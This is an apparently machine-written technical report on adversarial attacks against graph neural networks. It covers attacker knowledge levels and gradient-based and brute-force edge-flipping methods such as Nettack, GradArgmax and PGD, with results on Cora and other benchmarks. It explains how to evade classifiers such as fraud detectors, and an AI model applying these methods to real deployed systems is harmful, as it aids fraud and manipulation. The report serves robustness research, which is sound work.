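# White-box, gray-box and black-box attacks on graph neural networks, and how attacks transfer between models

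## What is attacked, and what may the attacker change?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data made up of items and the links between them, such as papers that cite each other, accounts that befriend each other, or atoms joined by bonds. It classifies an item using both the item's own properties and those of its neighbours. An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to the data that makes the model err. The model the attacker wants to mislead is called the victim model, or victim. Fraud is the usual motive in the literature. For example, *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) points out that a credit-scoring model may rate a borrower higher for having links to reliable customers, and that such links are easy to fake. An attack's success depends on what the attacker may change and how much of the victim the attacker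 can see, which ranges from all its parameters to nothing.

### Graphs and the models that classify them

Two matrices describe a graph with N nodes. The N × N adjacency matrix A has a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes and a 0 everywhere else. The feature matrix X has one row per node, which holds that node's properties. In Cora, a citation network used throughout this research, the nodes are 2,708 papers and the edges are 5,429 citation links. Each row of X records which of 1,433 words a paper uses. Almost all entries of A are 0, because only about one in 675 of Cora's roughly 3.7 million pairs of papers has a link.

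Every paper in Cora belongs to one of seven subject classes, and the task of node classification is to work out the classes of most papers from the known classes of a few. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, gave their model the labels of 20 papers per class, 140 in all, together with the words and links of every paper, and tested it on 1,000 others. (In graph classification, the other common task, each example is a whole graph with a single label, such as a drug molecule with its function.) Their model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), usually has two layers:

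Z = softmax(Â ReLU(Â X W₁) W₂)

The model first multiplies X, which holds 1,433 word entries for each Cora paper, by W₁, a matrix of weights learned in training. This leaves 16 numbers per paper. Multiplying by Â replaces each paper's numbers with a weighted sum of its own and its neighbours', and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The second weight matrix, W₂, then turns the 16 numbers into seven, one for each class. Multiplying by Â again mixes these among neighbours, and softmax converts them into probabilities. Row v of Z holds the model's class probabilities for paper v.

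The matrix Â is computed from A in two steps. Every node first receives an edge to itself, a self-loop, so that its own features are included when its neighbours' features are combined. The entry for two linked nodes i and j then becomes 1/√(dᵢdⱼ), where dᵢ is the number of edges at i, including the self-loop. This normalisation keeps nodes with many links from dominating the sums. It also means that a false link both adds the new neighbour's features and reduces the weight of the existing ones. For example, if a paper has three neighbours and each of them also has three, all the degrees are 4, and the paper's own features and those of each neighbour have weight 0.25. If an attacker links the paper to a fourth one that also had three neighbours, the new neighbour's features enter with weight 0.20, the weight of the paper's own features falls to 0.20, and the weight of each old neighbour's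 features falls to about 0.22.

The mixing accounts for much of the model's accuracy. Kipf and Welling's GCN classified 81.5% of Cora's test papers correctly, against 55.1% for a version that used the words and ignored the links. In *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018), one round of mixing raised a one-layer network's accuracy from 53% to 71%, and a two-layer GCN reached 80%. By adding or removing a few links, an attacker can push a GNN's accuracy below that of a network that ignores the graph, according to *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025).

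Two rounds of mixing reach only two steps along the edges, so a change far away in the graph doesn't affect a given node's prediction. Other architectures differ from the GCN mainly in how they mix, and some also in how far. The graph attention network, or GAT (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, *Graph Attention Networks*, 2017), computes a weight for each neighbour from the features of both nodes, whereas the GCN's weights depend only on the degrees. GraphSAGE (Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec, *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, 2017) samples a fixed number of neighbours, combines their features with a learned function and joins the result to the node's own features. APPNP (Klicpera, Bojchevski and Günnemann, *Predict then Propagate*, 2018) first predicts from each node's own features, then spreads the predictions along the edges by personalised PageRank, a random walk that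 keeps returning to its starting node. ChebNet (Defferrard, Bresson and Vandergheynst, *Convolutional Neural Networks on Graphs with Fast Localized Spectral Filtering*, 2016) filters the features with polynomials of the graph Laplacian (a matrix of degrees minus links), and the order of the polynomial sets how many steps the filter reaches. Graph transformers let nodes attend to one another, in many designs every node to every other. They typically take in the graph's structure through positional encodings, extra features such as the distance between two nodes (*Benchmarking Positional Encodings for GNNs and Graph Transformers*, 2024).

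These differences change how far the effect of changing a single edge can spread. In APPNP, a node's influence fades with distance but can extend beyond two steps. *A Generalization of Transformer Networks to Graphs* (2020) takes its positional encodings from the eigenvectors of the Laplacian. These depend on the whole graph, so flipping one edge could in principle change the inputs of distant nodes.

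### What the attacker may change, and how much

The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) lists three kinds of change. The attacker can add or delete edges, which flips entries of A. The attacker can modify the features of existing nodes, which alters entries of X. The attacker can also inject new nodes and link them to genuine ones, as a spammer does with fake accounts. Where nodes carry text, the attacker has a fourth option, which is to rewrite the text and let the model's own processing turn it into features. This is more constrained than flipping entries of X, because the result has to be a document somebody could have written, and an arbitrary set of flipped word entries may match no sensible abstract.

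Most early papers study attacks that change edges. Dai and colleagues considered only edge changes, arguing that a series of them can imitate adding or removing a node, and that choosing an edge is harder than choosing a node because the number of node pairs grows with the square of the number of nodes. The first argument seems to overlook that an attacker who injects a node also chooses its features, which rewiring existing nodes does not allow.

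Every attack works within a budget, because an attacker with no limit on changes could replace the whole graph. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, count every flipped entry of X and every flipped edge, and cap the total at Δ. Dai and colleagues limit the number of edge changes and also confine them to pairs of nodes within a few steps of each other, reasoning that befriending someone with no mutual friends looks suspicious. Akhondzadeh and colleagues set the budget as a share ε of the edges that touch the nodes under attack. A share suits attacks on many nodes better than attacks on one, since 5% of the edges of a typical Cora paper with four links rounds down to zero.

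A budget is a proxy for the real requirement that the change should go unnoticed and leave the correct answer the same. A person can check an image by looking at it, but cannot check a graph of thousands of nodes that way. An edge is also either present or absent, so a change to it cannot be made arbitrarily small. Zügner and colleagues therefore add a statistical test, which requires that the altered graph's degree distribution plausibly come from the same source as the original's. They also preserve the pattern of which features occur together. Dai and colleagues consider a stronger condition, that a gold-standard classifier confirms the true label has not changed, but such a classifier is seldom available.

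A budget for the whole graph can allow far too many changes at a single node. In Cora-ML, for example, changing 5% of the edges means 798 changes, while the average node has only 5.68 edges (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023, *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*). An attacker could use that budget to replace the entire neighbourhoods of a few nodes, and it is then hard to call a changed prediction an error. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues therefore add a local budget that limits the changes at each node. Akhondzadeh and colleagues also use a local constraint, for instance allowing an attack to raise a node's degree by no more than half.

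Two papers can also both report a "5% budget" but differ by a factor of two in how many changes they allow, depending on how they count edges. Klicpera and colleagues count 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges in Cora-ML, which is a different dataset from Cora. Five per cent of 7,981 is 399, so the figure of 798 probably counts each link once in each direction.

### Whom the attack is aimed at

For node classification, Jin and colleagues call an attack targeted if it aims to change the prediction for one node or a small set of nodes, and untargeted if it aims to lower accuracy across all the test nodes. Elsewhere in machine learning, "targeted" often means that the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, and "non-targeted" that any wrong answer will do. Dai and colleagues follow this second convention and call their attack non-targeted, but Jin and colleagues list it as targeted because it goes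 after individual nodes. Akhondzadeh and colleagues avoid part of the confusion by calling an attack on overall accuracy "global".

A model's prediction for a node also depends on the node's neighbours, so an attacker can mislead the model about a node without altering the node itself. Zügner and colleagues therefore distinguish the target, whose prediction the attacker wants to change, from the attacker nodes, which the attacker can manipulate. The attacker may change only the attacker nodes' features and edges that have an attacker node at one or both ends. The attack is direct if the target is the only attacker node, and an influencer attack if the target is not an attacker node. Their example is a fraudster who uses hijacked accounts to change how the model classifies an account the fraudster does not control.

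Influencer attacks are the more plausible threat in many settings, but the way a GCN aggregates features suggests that they are also weaker than direct attacks. A direct attack can add a new neighbour to the target's weighted sum, while an influencer attack can only change what the existing neighbours pass on or how much weight they have. The target's own features and its other neighbours dilute that change.

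### Before or after training

An evasion attack changes the graph after training, while the victim's parameters stay fixed. A poisoning attack changes the graph before training, so the victim trains on the altered data. Jin and colleagues write both as one problem, in which the attacker looks for an altered graph Ĝ, within the budget, on which the victim's predictions are as bad as possible. The victim's parameters θ* come from training on a graph G′. The attack is evasion if G′ is the clean graph and poisoning if G′ is Ĝ. Poisoning is harder to compute because each candidate change also alters θ*, so the attacker has to account for a whole training run within the search.

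Evasion attacks, which change test data, and poisoning attacks, which change training data, are difficult to separate on Cora. Node classification there is transductive: the training graph already contains the test papers, with their words and links, and only their labels are missing. If an attacker adds a link to a test paper and the model's operator then retrains on the current graph, the attack on test data becomes an attack on training data. Zügner and colleagues concluded that evasion with frozen parameters is unrealistic in the transductive setting, and they built attacks that still work after the model is retrained. In inductive learning, the model must handle nodes or graphs it has never seen. Hamilton and colleagues designed GraphSAGE for this case, with new Reddit posts as one example, and Veličković and colleagues trained GAT on 20 protein-interaction graphs and tested it on two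 others.

Gosch and colleagues found a different fault in the same setup. If the model has seen the clean graph, including the test nodes, a defender can store that graph and classify the stored copy at test time, ignoring any graph received later. Accuracy on clean data is unchanged, and evasion attacks have no effect. This proves that perfect robustness in this setting can come from memory alone, although it is not a practical defence.

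In practice, a model can also learn to ignore the edges without anyone intending it. Earlier work had reported that adversarial training, in which the model learns on graphs under attack, made GNNs more robust. Gosch and colleagues traced most of the gain to self-training, in which one model guesses the labels of the unlabelled nodes and a second model learns from those guesses. The guesses come from the clean graph and carry information about it into the second model. When the team combined both techniques with GPRGNN, an architecture that learns how much weight to give neighbours at each distance, its accuracy on Cora stayed almost constant under severe changes to the edges. The model had learned to match each paper's words to the guessed label and disregard the edges.

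Memorizing the clean graph doesn't help against poisoning, because the victim model is never trained on that graph. For evasion, Gosch and colleagues moved to a fully inductive setting that keeps validation and test nodes out of training. Akhondzadeh and colleagues do the same, and their search for damaging edges also skips pairs in which both nodes belong to the training graph, because a model could undo those changes from memory. The right set-up depends on the system. An operator who classifies a fixed archive and retrains whenever it changes should worry about poisoning, while one whose trained model receives new accounts every day should worry about inductive evasion. Evasion results on transductive Cora fit neither situation well, since a model may look robust there only because it has memorized the clean graph. Much of the older evidence is of this type.

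An attacker needs some way to tell which changes will do damage, but may not have access to the victim model. A surrogate model is a model that the attacker trains and controls, and uses in place of the victim to design the attack. A transfer attack is a change designed on a surrogate and applied unaltered to the victim. Nettack, by Zügner and colleagues, works this way. The graph it produces can be used for evasion if the victim is trained before the change, or for poisoning if the victim is trained after it.

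## What does an attacker know under white-box, gray-box and black-box access?

Researchers use the terms white-box, gray-box and black-box to classify what an attacker has access to. This may include the victim model's parameters, which make a surrogate unnecessary, or data for training a surrogate. The terms cover several separate kinds of information rather than a single scale from full knowledge to none, and papers group these kinds differently. As a result, the same attack can count as gray-box in one survey and black-box in another.

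### What there is to know

The parameters are the numbers the victim learned in training, such as the matrices W₁ and W₂ of a GCN. The architecture specifies how to combine them, including the type and number of layers. An attacker who has both can run their own copy of the victim and compute its gradients, which estimate how much the victim's error would grow if an entry of A or X changed slightly. Some attackers know only the architecture, for example because a company has described its system in a paper.

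Training labels are the known classes that the victim model was trained on. In the usual Cora set-up, these are the subjects of 140 papers. With these labels and the graph, an attacker can train a model on the same data as the victim. The true class of the node under attack is separate information and is often easier to get. For example, a fraudster knows that their own account is fraudulent without seeing the company's records.

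An attacker may know all or only part of the graph, but needs some of it even when they know the victim model's parameters. To compute a two-layer GCN's prediction for a node, for example, the attacker needs the features and degrees of every node within two steps of it. *A Survey of Adversarial Learning on Graph* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) argues that even a white-box attack fails without some minimum knowledge of the graph, such as some of its connections or the features of certain nodes.

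The victim's outputs can also guide an attack. A score-based query returns the victim's confidence in each class, and a label-only query returns just the predicted class. Scores help more because they can change before the label does. If deleting an edge lowers the victim's confidence in the correct class from 0.9 to 0.6, the label stays the same, and an attacker who sees only labels cannot tell that the deletion helped.

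The number of queries an attack needs also matters. A genetic algorithm that Dai and colleagues tested in 2018 keeps 100 candidate graphs and improves them over 10 rounds, so one attack evaluates the victim model about 1,000 times. An attacker with a private copy of the model can do this unnoticed, but one who has to send each candidate to the victim may reach a query limit or attract attention.

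In this report, white-box access means that the attacker knows the victim's architecture and parameters and can compute its gradients. A gray-box attacker lacks the parameters and gradients but has some of the victim's training information, usually the graph and the training labels. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the victim's internals or training labels and can at most see its outputs. Both gray-box and black-box attacks can be query-free, meaning that they use no output from the victim.

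| Item of knowledge | White-box | Gray-box | Black-box, score-based | Black-box, label-only | Black-box, query-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters and gradients | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Architecture | Yes | Sometimes | No | No | No |
| Training labels | Usually | Usually | No | No | No |
| Graph and features | Usually all | Usually all | All or part | All or part | All or part |
| Confidence scores | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | No | No |
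| Predicted labels | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Queries to the victim | None needed | Often none | As many as the victim allows | As many as the victim allows | None |

The terms white-box, gray-box and black-box don't specify how much of the graph the attacker knows. A black-box attacker may know every edge, so a paper has to state this separately.

### The 2018 ordering

Dai and colleagues proposed an early ranking of four settings for attacks on graphs, based on how much the attacker can learn from the victim model. The white-box setting ranks first because the attacker may use any information about the victim. Two "practical black-box" settings come next, in which the attacker sees only predictions. The victim returns confidence scores in the higher-ranked of the two and only labels in the other. The restricted black-box setting ranks last, since the attacker may query the victim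 about some samples but has to attack others without any queries.

The first two steps down the ranking follow logically, because anyone who can run the model can compute its scores, and anyone with the scores can find the label by picking the highest. The last step is less certain. It holds if the restricted attacker gets labels for fewer samples. But if the restricted attacker gets scores for a few samples, they know something that an attacker with labels for all samples does not, and vice versa.

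The damage that Dai and colleagues measured does not follow their ranking of the access levels. An ideal attacker would never do worse with more information, because it could ignore the excess, but real attack methods are not ideal. In one experiment, the victim model counted the connected components of small synthetic graphs of 15 to 20 nodes. With two rounds of message passing, it was right 93.2% of the time on clean graphs. A white-box gradient attack reduced its accuracy to 69.5%, while the score-based genetic algorithm reduced it to 39.9% and RL-S2V, a label-only attack, to 42.9%. Dai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the pooling step, which merges all the nodes into one summary of the graph and makes the gradients for most edges similar.

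On Cora, the three attacks did almost equally well. Each could delete one edge within two steps of the target, and accuracy fell from 81.0% to 71.3% with gradients, 71.2% with scores and 71.2% with labels. Trying every permitted deletion reduced it to 70.7%, so extra knowledge could have helped the attacker very little. The restricted attack, tested on a separate set of Cora nodes, lowered accuracy from 80.2% to 75.0%. That is a little over half the drop from an exhaustive search, which reached 70.8%. In this test, losing the ability to query the victim model about the target mattered much more than losing the gradients or the scores.

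The ranking also covers only what the attacker learns from the victim, not what the attacker knows about the training labels or the graph. It therefore doesn't classify an attacker who has the training labels but never queries the victim. Many attacks that use a surrogate involve such an attacker.

### Where the definitions disagree

Jin and colleagues distinguish gray-box from black-box access by whether the attacker can see the training labels. Neither attacker can see the model's parameters. The gray-box attacker uses the training labels to train a surrogate. The black-box attacker doesn't have them, but still gets the full adjacency and feature matrices and may query the victim for scores or labels. The distinction matters in practice because the labels let the attacker copy the victim's training. However, an attacker with enough queries can get around the missing labels by having the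 victim label the nodes and then training a surrogate on those answers.

In their survey, Chen and colleagues give a different example of a gray-box attacker, one who knows only the victim's architecture. They also write the attacker's knowledge as a tuple, K = (D, f, θ), where D is the dataset, f the training algorithm and θ the learned parameters. A white-box attacker with full knowledge of the data knows all three. For an attacker who relies on a surrogate, the tuple becomes (D_train, f̂, θ̂), where D_train is the training data and the hats mark the surrogate's algorithm and parameters.

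The tuple is useful mainly because it separates knowledge of the data from knowledge of the model. Chen and colleagues grade knowledge of the data as perfect, moderate or minimal. However, they give gray-box and black-box attacks the same tuple. The tuple also has no entry for the victim model's outputs, so it does not distinguish an attacker who sees scores from one who sees only labels.

Two other surveys nearly contradict each other about poisoning. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data*, Sun, Dou and colleagues (2018) define a gray-box attacker loosely as one with limited information, and a black-box attacker as one who can only query the victim on some samples. They conclude that a black-box attacker generally cannot poison the model. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks*, Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022) use only two classes, white-box and black-box,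 and count all poisoning as black-box. They reason that poisoning happens before training, when the victim has no trained parameters for an attacker to know.

It still seems useful to distinguish poisoning attackers by what they know, even though the victim model's parameters do not exist yet when they attack. An attacker who knows the architecture, the training procedure and the labels can simulate the training and get close to the parameters that the victim will end up with, which an attacker who knows only the graph cannot do. Jin and colleagues accept that poisoning can be white-box and list several such attacks.

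Ma, Deng and Mei (2021) remark in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* that the borders between the three categories are blurry and that the meaning of "black-box" varies widely. They note that most earlier black-box attacks on node classification still let the attacker see predictions or internal representations such as node embeddings, the vectors that a model computes for each node. Their own setting forbids all probing of the victim model. They add that computer-vision researchers sometimes call a similar setting "no-box", a term that the survey by Chen and colleagues uses for attacks designed on a surrogate model.

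Ma and colleagues restrict the attacker's access to the model but let it see every link in the graph. The attacker uses these links to compute how far each node's influence spreads in a random walk, and chooses which nodes to alter based on the result. In their derivation, the walk has as many steps as the victim model has layers, so the attacker also has to know or guess the number of layers.

For example, the attacker in Nettack, an attack by Zügner and colleagues, knows the graph and the training labels and uses them to train a surrogate model. The attacker does not see the parameters of the victim model or query that model.

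| Scheme | What decides the category | Where Nettack falls |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues, 2018 paper | What the attacker learns from the victim | No place: neither gradients nor queries |
| Jin and colleagues | Training labels | Gray-box |
| Ma and colleagues | No fixed rule | Gray-box |
| Sun and colleagues | Limited information, or queries only | Gray-box, by their definition |
| Chen and colleagues, survey | Data, algorithm and parameters | Gray-box or black-box |
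| Dai and colleagues, 2022 survey | Whether the attacker knows the parameters | Black-box |

Under the definitions used here, Nettack is a gray-box attack. The 2022 survey by Dai and colleagues classifies both it and RL-S2V as black-box, even though Nettack's attacker has the training labels and makes no queries, while RL-S2V's attacker queries the model and doesn't need the training labels. A comparison of "black-box" success rates that includes both attacks therefore mixes two different threats.

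### How two papers from 2026 use the words

In *Blackknife*, Gao, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe what they call a strict black-box attack on heterogeneous GNNs, which handle graphs with several types of node and link. The attacker cannot see the victim model's architecture, parameters or outputs, and sees only the links attached directly to the target nodes. The attacker also knows the targets' true classes and the features of the targets, their neighbours and a limited set of candidates for new links. Blackknife trains a surrogate model on this information.

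Under the definitions above, this is a query-free black-box attack, provided that the victim did not train on the targets' labels. HGAttack, an earlier attack, also relies on a surrogate and makes no queries, but Gao and colleagues describe it as gray-box. The relevant difference in their comparison is that HGAttack has access to more of the graph. They therefore seem to classify attacks partly by how much of the graph the attacker can access, whereas Jin and colleagues give even a black-box attacker access to the whole graph.

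*Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BadGraph as a black-box attack on graphs whose nodes carry text. BadGraph uses a large language model to choose edges and rewrite text. The attacker has no access to the victim's architecture, parameters, training procedure or text encoder, which turns text into features. The older schemes do not list the encoder as something an attacker might know, but an attacker without it can read every document in the graph and still not know the feature matrix X.

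BadGraph's attacker knows the whole graph, because the search for a misleading neighbour ranks every other node by how little it resembles the target. To compare nodes, the attack first computes their embeddings with a GNN such as a GCN. Under the definitions above, the attack is gray-box if the attacker trains this GNN on the victim's training labels, and black-box otherwise. The stated limits on the attacker's knowledge do not mention training labels, so they do not show which case applies.

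"Query" can also refer to a call to a model other than the victim. Chen and colleagues report that BadGraph needs only two queries per target, but these go to the attacker's own language model, and the procedure never queries the victim model.

In both papers, "black-box" describes an attack designed without using the victim model, though two papers are too few to establish a general usage. In the 2018 ordering, a practical black-box attacker depends on the victim model's outputs, so the term alone doesn't show whether an attacker makes thousands of queries or none.

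### Which real attackers have which access?

An insider, such as an engineer at the company that runs the model, may have white-box access. An outsider may have it too, because developers often release pretrained GNNs to third parties, according to a 2022 survey by Dai and colleagues. If a company builds its system on such a release, an attacker can download the same parameters. If the company then trains the model further, the attacker's copy no longer matches it exactly but is still a good surrogate.

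Jin and colleagues say that white-box access is unavailable in most real cases, and the survey by Chen and colleagues calls it impracticable because the complete knowledge it requires is hard to obtain. Both still consider white-box attacks useful for estimating the worst that could happen to a model.

The estimate of a model's robustness depends on how strong the attack is. In the 2018 experiment on small synthetic graphs, Dai and colleagues also tested a victim model with four rounds of message passing. Its accuracy was 95.8% under the gradient attack, slightly higher than the 95.1% under random changes. An evaluator who used only the gradient attack would have called the model robust, but the score-based attack reduced its accuracy to 65.3%.

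Gray-box access to the graph and the training labels is realistic for a citation network, where the links and the subject of each paper are public. It is less realistic for a fraud detector, because the training labels record which accounts or payments the company has found to be fraudulent, and outsiders rarely see such records. A plausible gray-box attacker would be an employee or contractor who works with the data but not with the model. The gray-box setting is common in research, perhaps partly because the benchmark datasets come with all their labels.

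Someone who uses a model through an API, a service that accepts inputs and returns scores or labels, has black-box access. This setting fits graph classification best. The 2022 survey by Dai and colleagues gives the example of predicting a drug's properties. A user who submits a molecule knows its whole graph, and can change a bond and resubmit it as often as the service permits.

Queries are much harder to make when the victim model classifies accounts in a live network. To test a false link, the attacker has to create it, wait until the operator scores the account again, and infer the result from something visible, such as a blocked payment. The genetic algorithm's 1,000 evaluations are easy to run on a molecule but would be slow and conspicuous here. The attacker is also likely to get a label at best, since an operator has little reason to show a suspected fraudster the model's confidence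 scores.

An ordinary account holder on a social network knows still less. Ma and colleagues consider an attacker who controls a few accounts but has neither the model's parameters nor its predictions for most users. In their example, the attacker hacks a few carefully chosen accounts and changes the users' demographic details so that more people see certain political content. If the attacker can observe how the model treats those accounts, this resembles the restricted setting of 2018, in which an attacker learns from some samples and attacks others.

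Such attackers are also limited by what they can change. Dai and colleagues note in their 2022 survey that creating new accounts is much easier than hacking existing ones or the company's servers. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, an attacker in an online shop can add purchases but cannot delete the records of old ones. Even an attacker who knows exactly which edge to remove may therefore be unable to remove it.

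### How realistic is full knowledge of the graph?

In their survey, Chen and colleagues call perfect knowledge of the dataset the most common assumption in earlier work, and an impractical one. Very few of the attacks they reviewed used less. Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on the network. Anyone can assemble a citation graph from published papers. By contrast, one graph that Dai and colleagues used in their 2018 experiments links buyers, sellers and credit cards through a single day's transactions on an e-commerce site. It has 2,382,980 nodes and 8,101,757 edges, and a buyer would normally see only their own transactions.

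An attacker with partial knowledge can acquire more. The 2022 survey by Dai and colleagues cites a 2021 leak that put the personal data of more than half a billion Facebook users online. Such a leak may not include friendships, but the survey also describes attacks that reconstruct a graph's links, generally from its node embeddings. An operator who shares embeddings with partners may therefore reveal part of the network.

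Some attacks need little knowledge of the graph. Gao and colleagues report competitive success rates for Blackknife against five victim architectures, although its attacker sees only the links that touch the targets. The attacker also knows the features of possible new neighbours, which many account holders do not. Blackknife tries to change the predictions for particular nodes. An attacker who wants to lower accuracy across the whole network, as in the work of Ma and colleagues, has to find the nodes with the widest influence, and the links around one account are not enough to identify them.

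## What does an attacker gain from the victim's gradients?

The victim's gradients let a white-box attacker compare possible changes to a graph with little computation. One backward pass through a GCN rates all of Cora's roughly 3.7 million pairs of papers, including pairs with no link, whereas testing each change separately would take 3.7 million runs of the model. The ratings are approximate because a gradient measures the effect of a very small change, while the attacker has to add or remove a whole edge. The attacker can also see any defence built into the victim, and attacks that use this knowledge have removed much of the robustness that earlier papers reported.

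### The gradient of an edge

Dai and colleagues found a way to differentiate with respect to an edge for GradArgmax, their gradient attack of 2018. They give every pair of nodes u and v a coefficient α_uv, which is 1 if the graph links the two and 0 if it doesn't, and the model multiplies any message from u to v by α_uv. With these values the model's output is the same as before. But the coefficient is now an ordinary number in the calculation, so the loss L, which measures the victim's error, has a derivative with respect to it:

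∂L/∂α_uv = Σₖ (∂L/∂μ⁽ᵏ⁾)ᵀ · ∂μ⁽ᵏ⁾/∂α_uv

Here μ⁽ᵏ⁾ stands for the node embeddings after layer k. The sum runs over all layers because an edge carries messages in each of them. Even an absent edge can have a large derivative. If its contribution to the target is α·m, where m is the message u would send, then at α = 0 the contribution is 0, but its derivative with respect to α is m.

At each step, GradArgmax greedily picks the node pair whose derivative has the largest absolute value among the changes the budget allows, and it repeats this until the budget runs out. A positive derivative means that increasing the edge's weight would raise the loss, so the attack adds the edge, and it deletes the edge if the derivative is negative. The attack can't use a positive derivative on an edge that already exists or a negative one where there is no edge.

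For single edge deletions on citation networks, the gradient-based attack GradArgmax works almost as well as possible. On Citeseer, it lowered a GCN's accuracy from 71.6% to 63.0%, while trying every permitted deletion lowered it to 62.5%. On Pubmed, it lowered accuracy to 72.4%, against 71.8% for the exhaustive search. GradArgmax was weaker on an e-commerce graph of buyers, sellers and credit cards, where the exhaustive search reduced accuracy from 88.67% to 85.22%. GradArgmax reduced it to 86.33%, about two-thirds of that drop. The label-only attack RL-S2V reduced it further, to 85.43%, without using gradients.

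### Where the gradient misleads

A gradient can rank two edges in the wrong order. For example, an attacker on a one-layer GCN without ReLU might be able to link a target paper to either paper P or paper Q. Counting self-loops, the target has three neighbours and degree 4, P has no links and degree 1, and Q has one link and degree 2. Under the GCN's normalisation, a new edge with coefficient α has the weight α/√((4 + α)(d + α)), where d is the candidate's degree. At α = 0, the slope of this expression is 0.50 for P and 0.35 for Q. Adding the whole edge gives lower weights, 0.32 for P and 0.26 for Q, and the drop is larger for P.

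Now suppose that Q's features push the prediction towards a wrong class 1.3 times as hard as P's. The gradient then ranks P above Q, by 0.50 to 0.46, but adding the edge to Q does more damage, by 0.34 to 0.32. Either edge weakens the influence of the target's existing neighbours by the same amount, so that effect doesn't change the comparison. The gradient's error is largest for nodes with few links, because one more edge changes their normalisation most, and citation networks have many such nodes.

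ReLU can make the ranking worse. A hidden unit that ReLU has set to zero passes back no gradient, so the ranking leaves it out, even if adding a whole edge would switch it on. The effect of one flip also depends on the others. The fast gradient attack (FGA) computes the gradient once on the clean graph and flips all the top-ranked edges together, which treats their effects as additive. An attacker can account for the interaction by recomputing the gradient after every flip, but the gradient still only approximates the effect of flipping a whole edge.

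When Zügner and colleagues built Nettack, they compared the gradient for candidate changes with the change in loss that each one actually caused, and found that the gradient was a poor approximation on discrete data. Nettack therefore scores each candidate by the effect of the whole flip on a simplified surrogate model.

With white-box access, an attacker can do the same on the victim itself. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) tested an attack called Greedy Brute Force. It tries every edge flip at the target or at one of the target's neighbours, runs the model on each result, keeps the most damaging flip and repeats. This was their most effective method for attacking single nodes, and gradient attacks and Nettack rarely beat it.

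Greedy Brute Force doesn't use gradients. It needs only the victim's outputs, but it needs a great many of them. In the study's version of Cora-ML, which has 2,485 nodes, a target with four neighbours has about 12,000 candidate flips at each step. An attacker with a private copy of the model can test that many for one node. Attacking the whole test set would take nearly 800 million runs, because there are about 3.1 million node pairs to try for each of 253 flips (5% of the edges). For attacks of that size on a trained model, the strongest method in the same study was a gradient attack. Gradients seem most useful when there are too many possible flips to test directly.

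### Treating flips as probabilities

The gradient attack that did best there descends from Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*. Their attack doesn't commit to one edge at a time. It gives every pair of nodes a number s between 0 and 1, which says how much of a flip to apply. If s is 0.3, an absent edge gets weight 0.3 and an existing edge drops to weight 0.7. The altered graph is

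A′ = A + C ∘ S

where S holds the values of s, C is +1 for absent edges and −1 for existing ones, and ∘ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. The attack can now improve all the values of s together by ordinary gradient steps.

A gradient step may push values outside the range from 0 to 1, or push their sum over the budget. After each step, the attack therefore projects the values, which means moving them to the nearest permitted ones. If clipping the values to between 0 and 1 is enough to bring their sum within the budget, the attack does only that. Otherwise, it first subtracts the same amount from every value, chosen so that the sum after clipping equals the budget. For example, if the budget is one flip and a step produces 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, subtracting 0.3 gives 0.6, 0.4 and −0.1. The last value is clipped to 0, so the sum is exactly 1. This method is called projected gradient descent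 (PGD).

The attacker still has to turn the fractional edges into a real graph. Xu and colleagues treat each s as the probability of flipping that edge and draw 20 random graphs. They discard any that exceed the budget and keep the most damaging of the rest. In the example, a draw has a 0.24 probability of flipping both of the first two edges, in which case it exceeds the budget and is discarded.

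In their tests, a GCN misclassified 18.2% of Cora's test papers on the clean graph. With a budget of 5% of the edges, a greedy gradient attack raised the error to 25.2% and PGD raised it to 28.0%. DICE, a heuristic that deletes links within classes and adds links between them without using gradients, reached only 18.9%. On Citeseer, the error rose from 28.9% to 34.6% with the greedy attack, and to 36.0% or 37.1% with PGD, depending on the loss. PGD probably does better partly because it can lower a value of s that it raised earlier, whereas a greedy attack never reverses a flip.

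PGD only moves the mismatch between gradients and flips to the last step. During the optimisation the victim processes a graph with fractional edges, and a damaging set of small fractions may have no equally damaging counterpart made of whole edges. Mujkanovic and colleagues call this the relaxation gap and name it and limited scalability as the main drawbacks of PGD on graphs. Their own version of PGD draws 100 graphs at the end.

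Xu and colleagues also attacked a model whose owner retrains it on the altered graph. Their attack alternates between changing the graph and updating the model's weights. Another approach to poisoning differentiates through the training run to get derivatives called meta-gradients.

### Larger graphs and the choice of loss

PGD stores a value for every pair of nodes, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) report in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* that such an attack needs about 20 GB on Pubmed, which has 19,717 nodes. For a graph of 2.5 million nodes, storing one four-byte number per pair would take about 25 terabytes.

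PR-BCD (projected randomised block coordinate descent) relies on the final answer containing few flips. It draws a random block of node pairs and runs PGD steps on that block alone. After each step, it keeps the pairs whose values are above zero and replaces the others with new random pairs. If more than half of the block has non-zero values, it drops the lowest ones so that at least half of the block is always new. After a set number of rounds, the attack stops drawing new pairs and fine-tunes those it has. Memory use grows with the size of the block, not with the number of possible edges.

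On a large graph, PR-BCD never examines most pairs of nodes. Skipping pairs appears to weaken the attack little on small datasets, where PR-BCD did about as well as full PGD over a wide range of block sizes, and sometimes better. On larger graphs the block size mattered more. Geisler and colleagues used the method to attack all the nodes of a graph with 2.5 million nodes. They also attacked single nodes in a graph of 111 million nodes, using a version of the method extended to a GNN architecture built for graphs that large.

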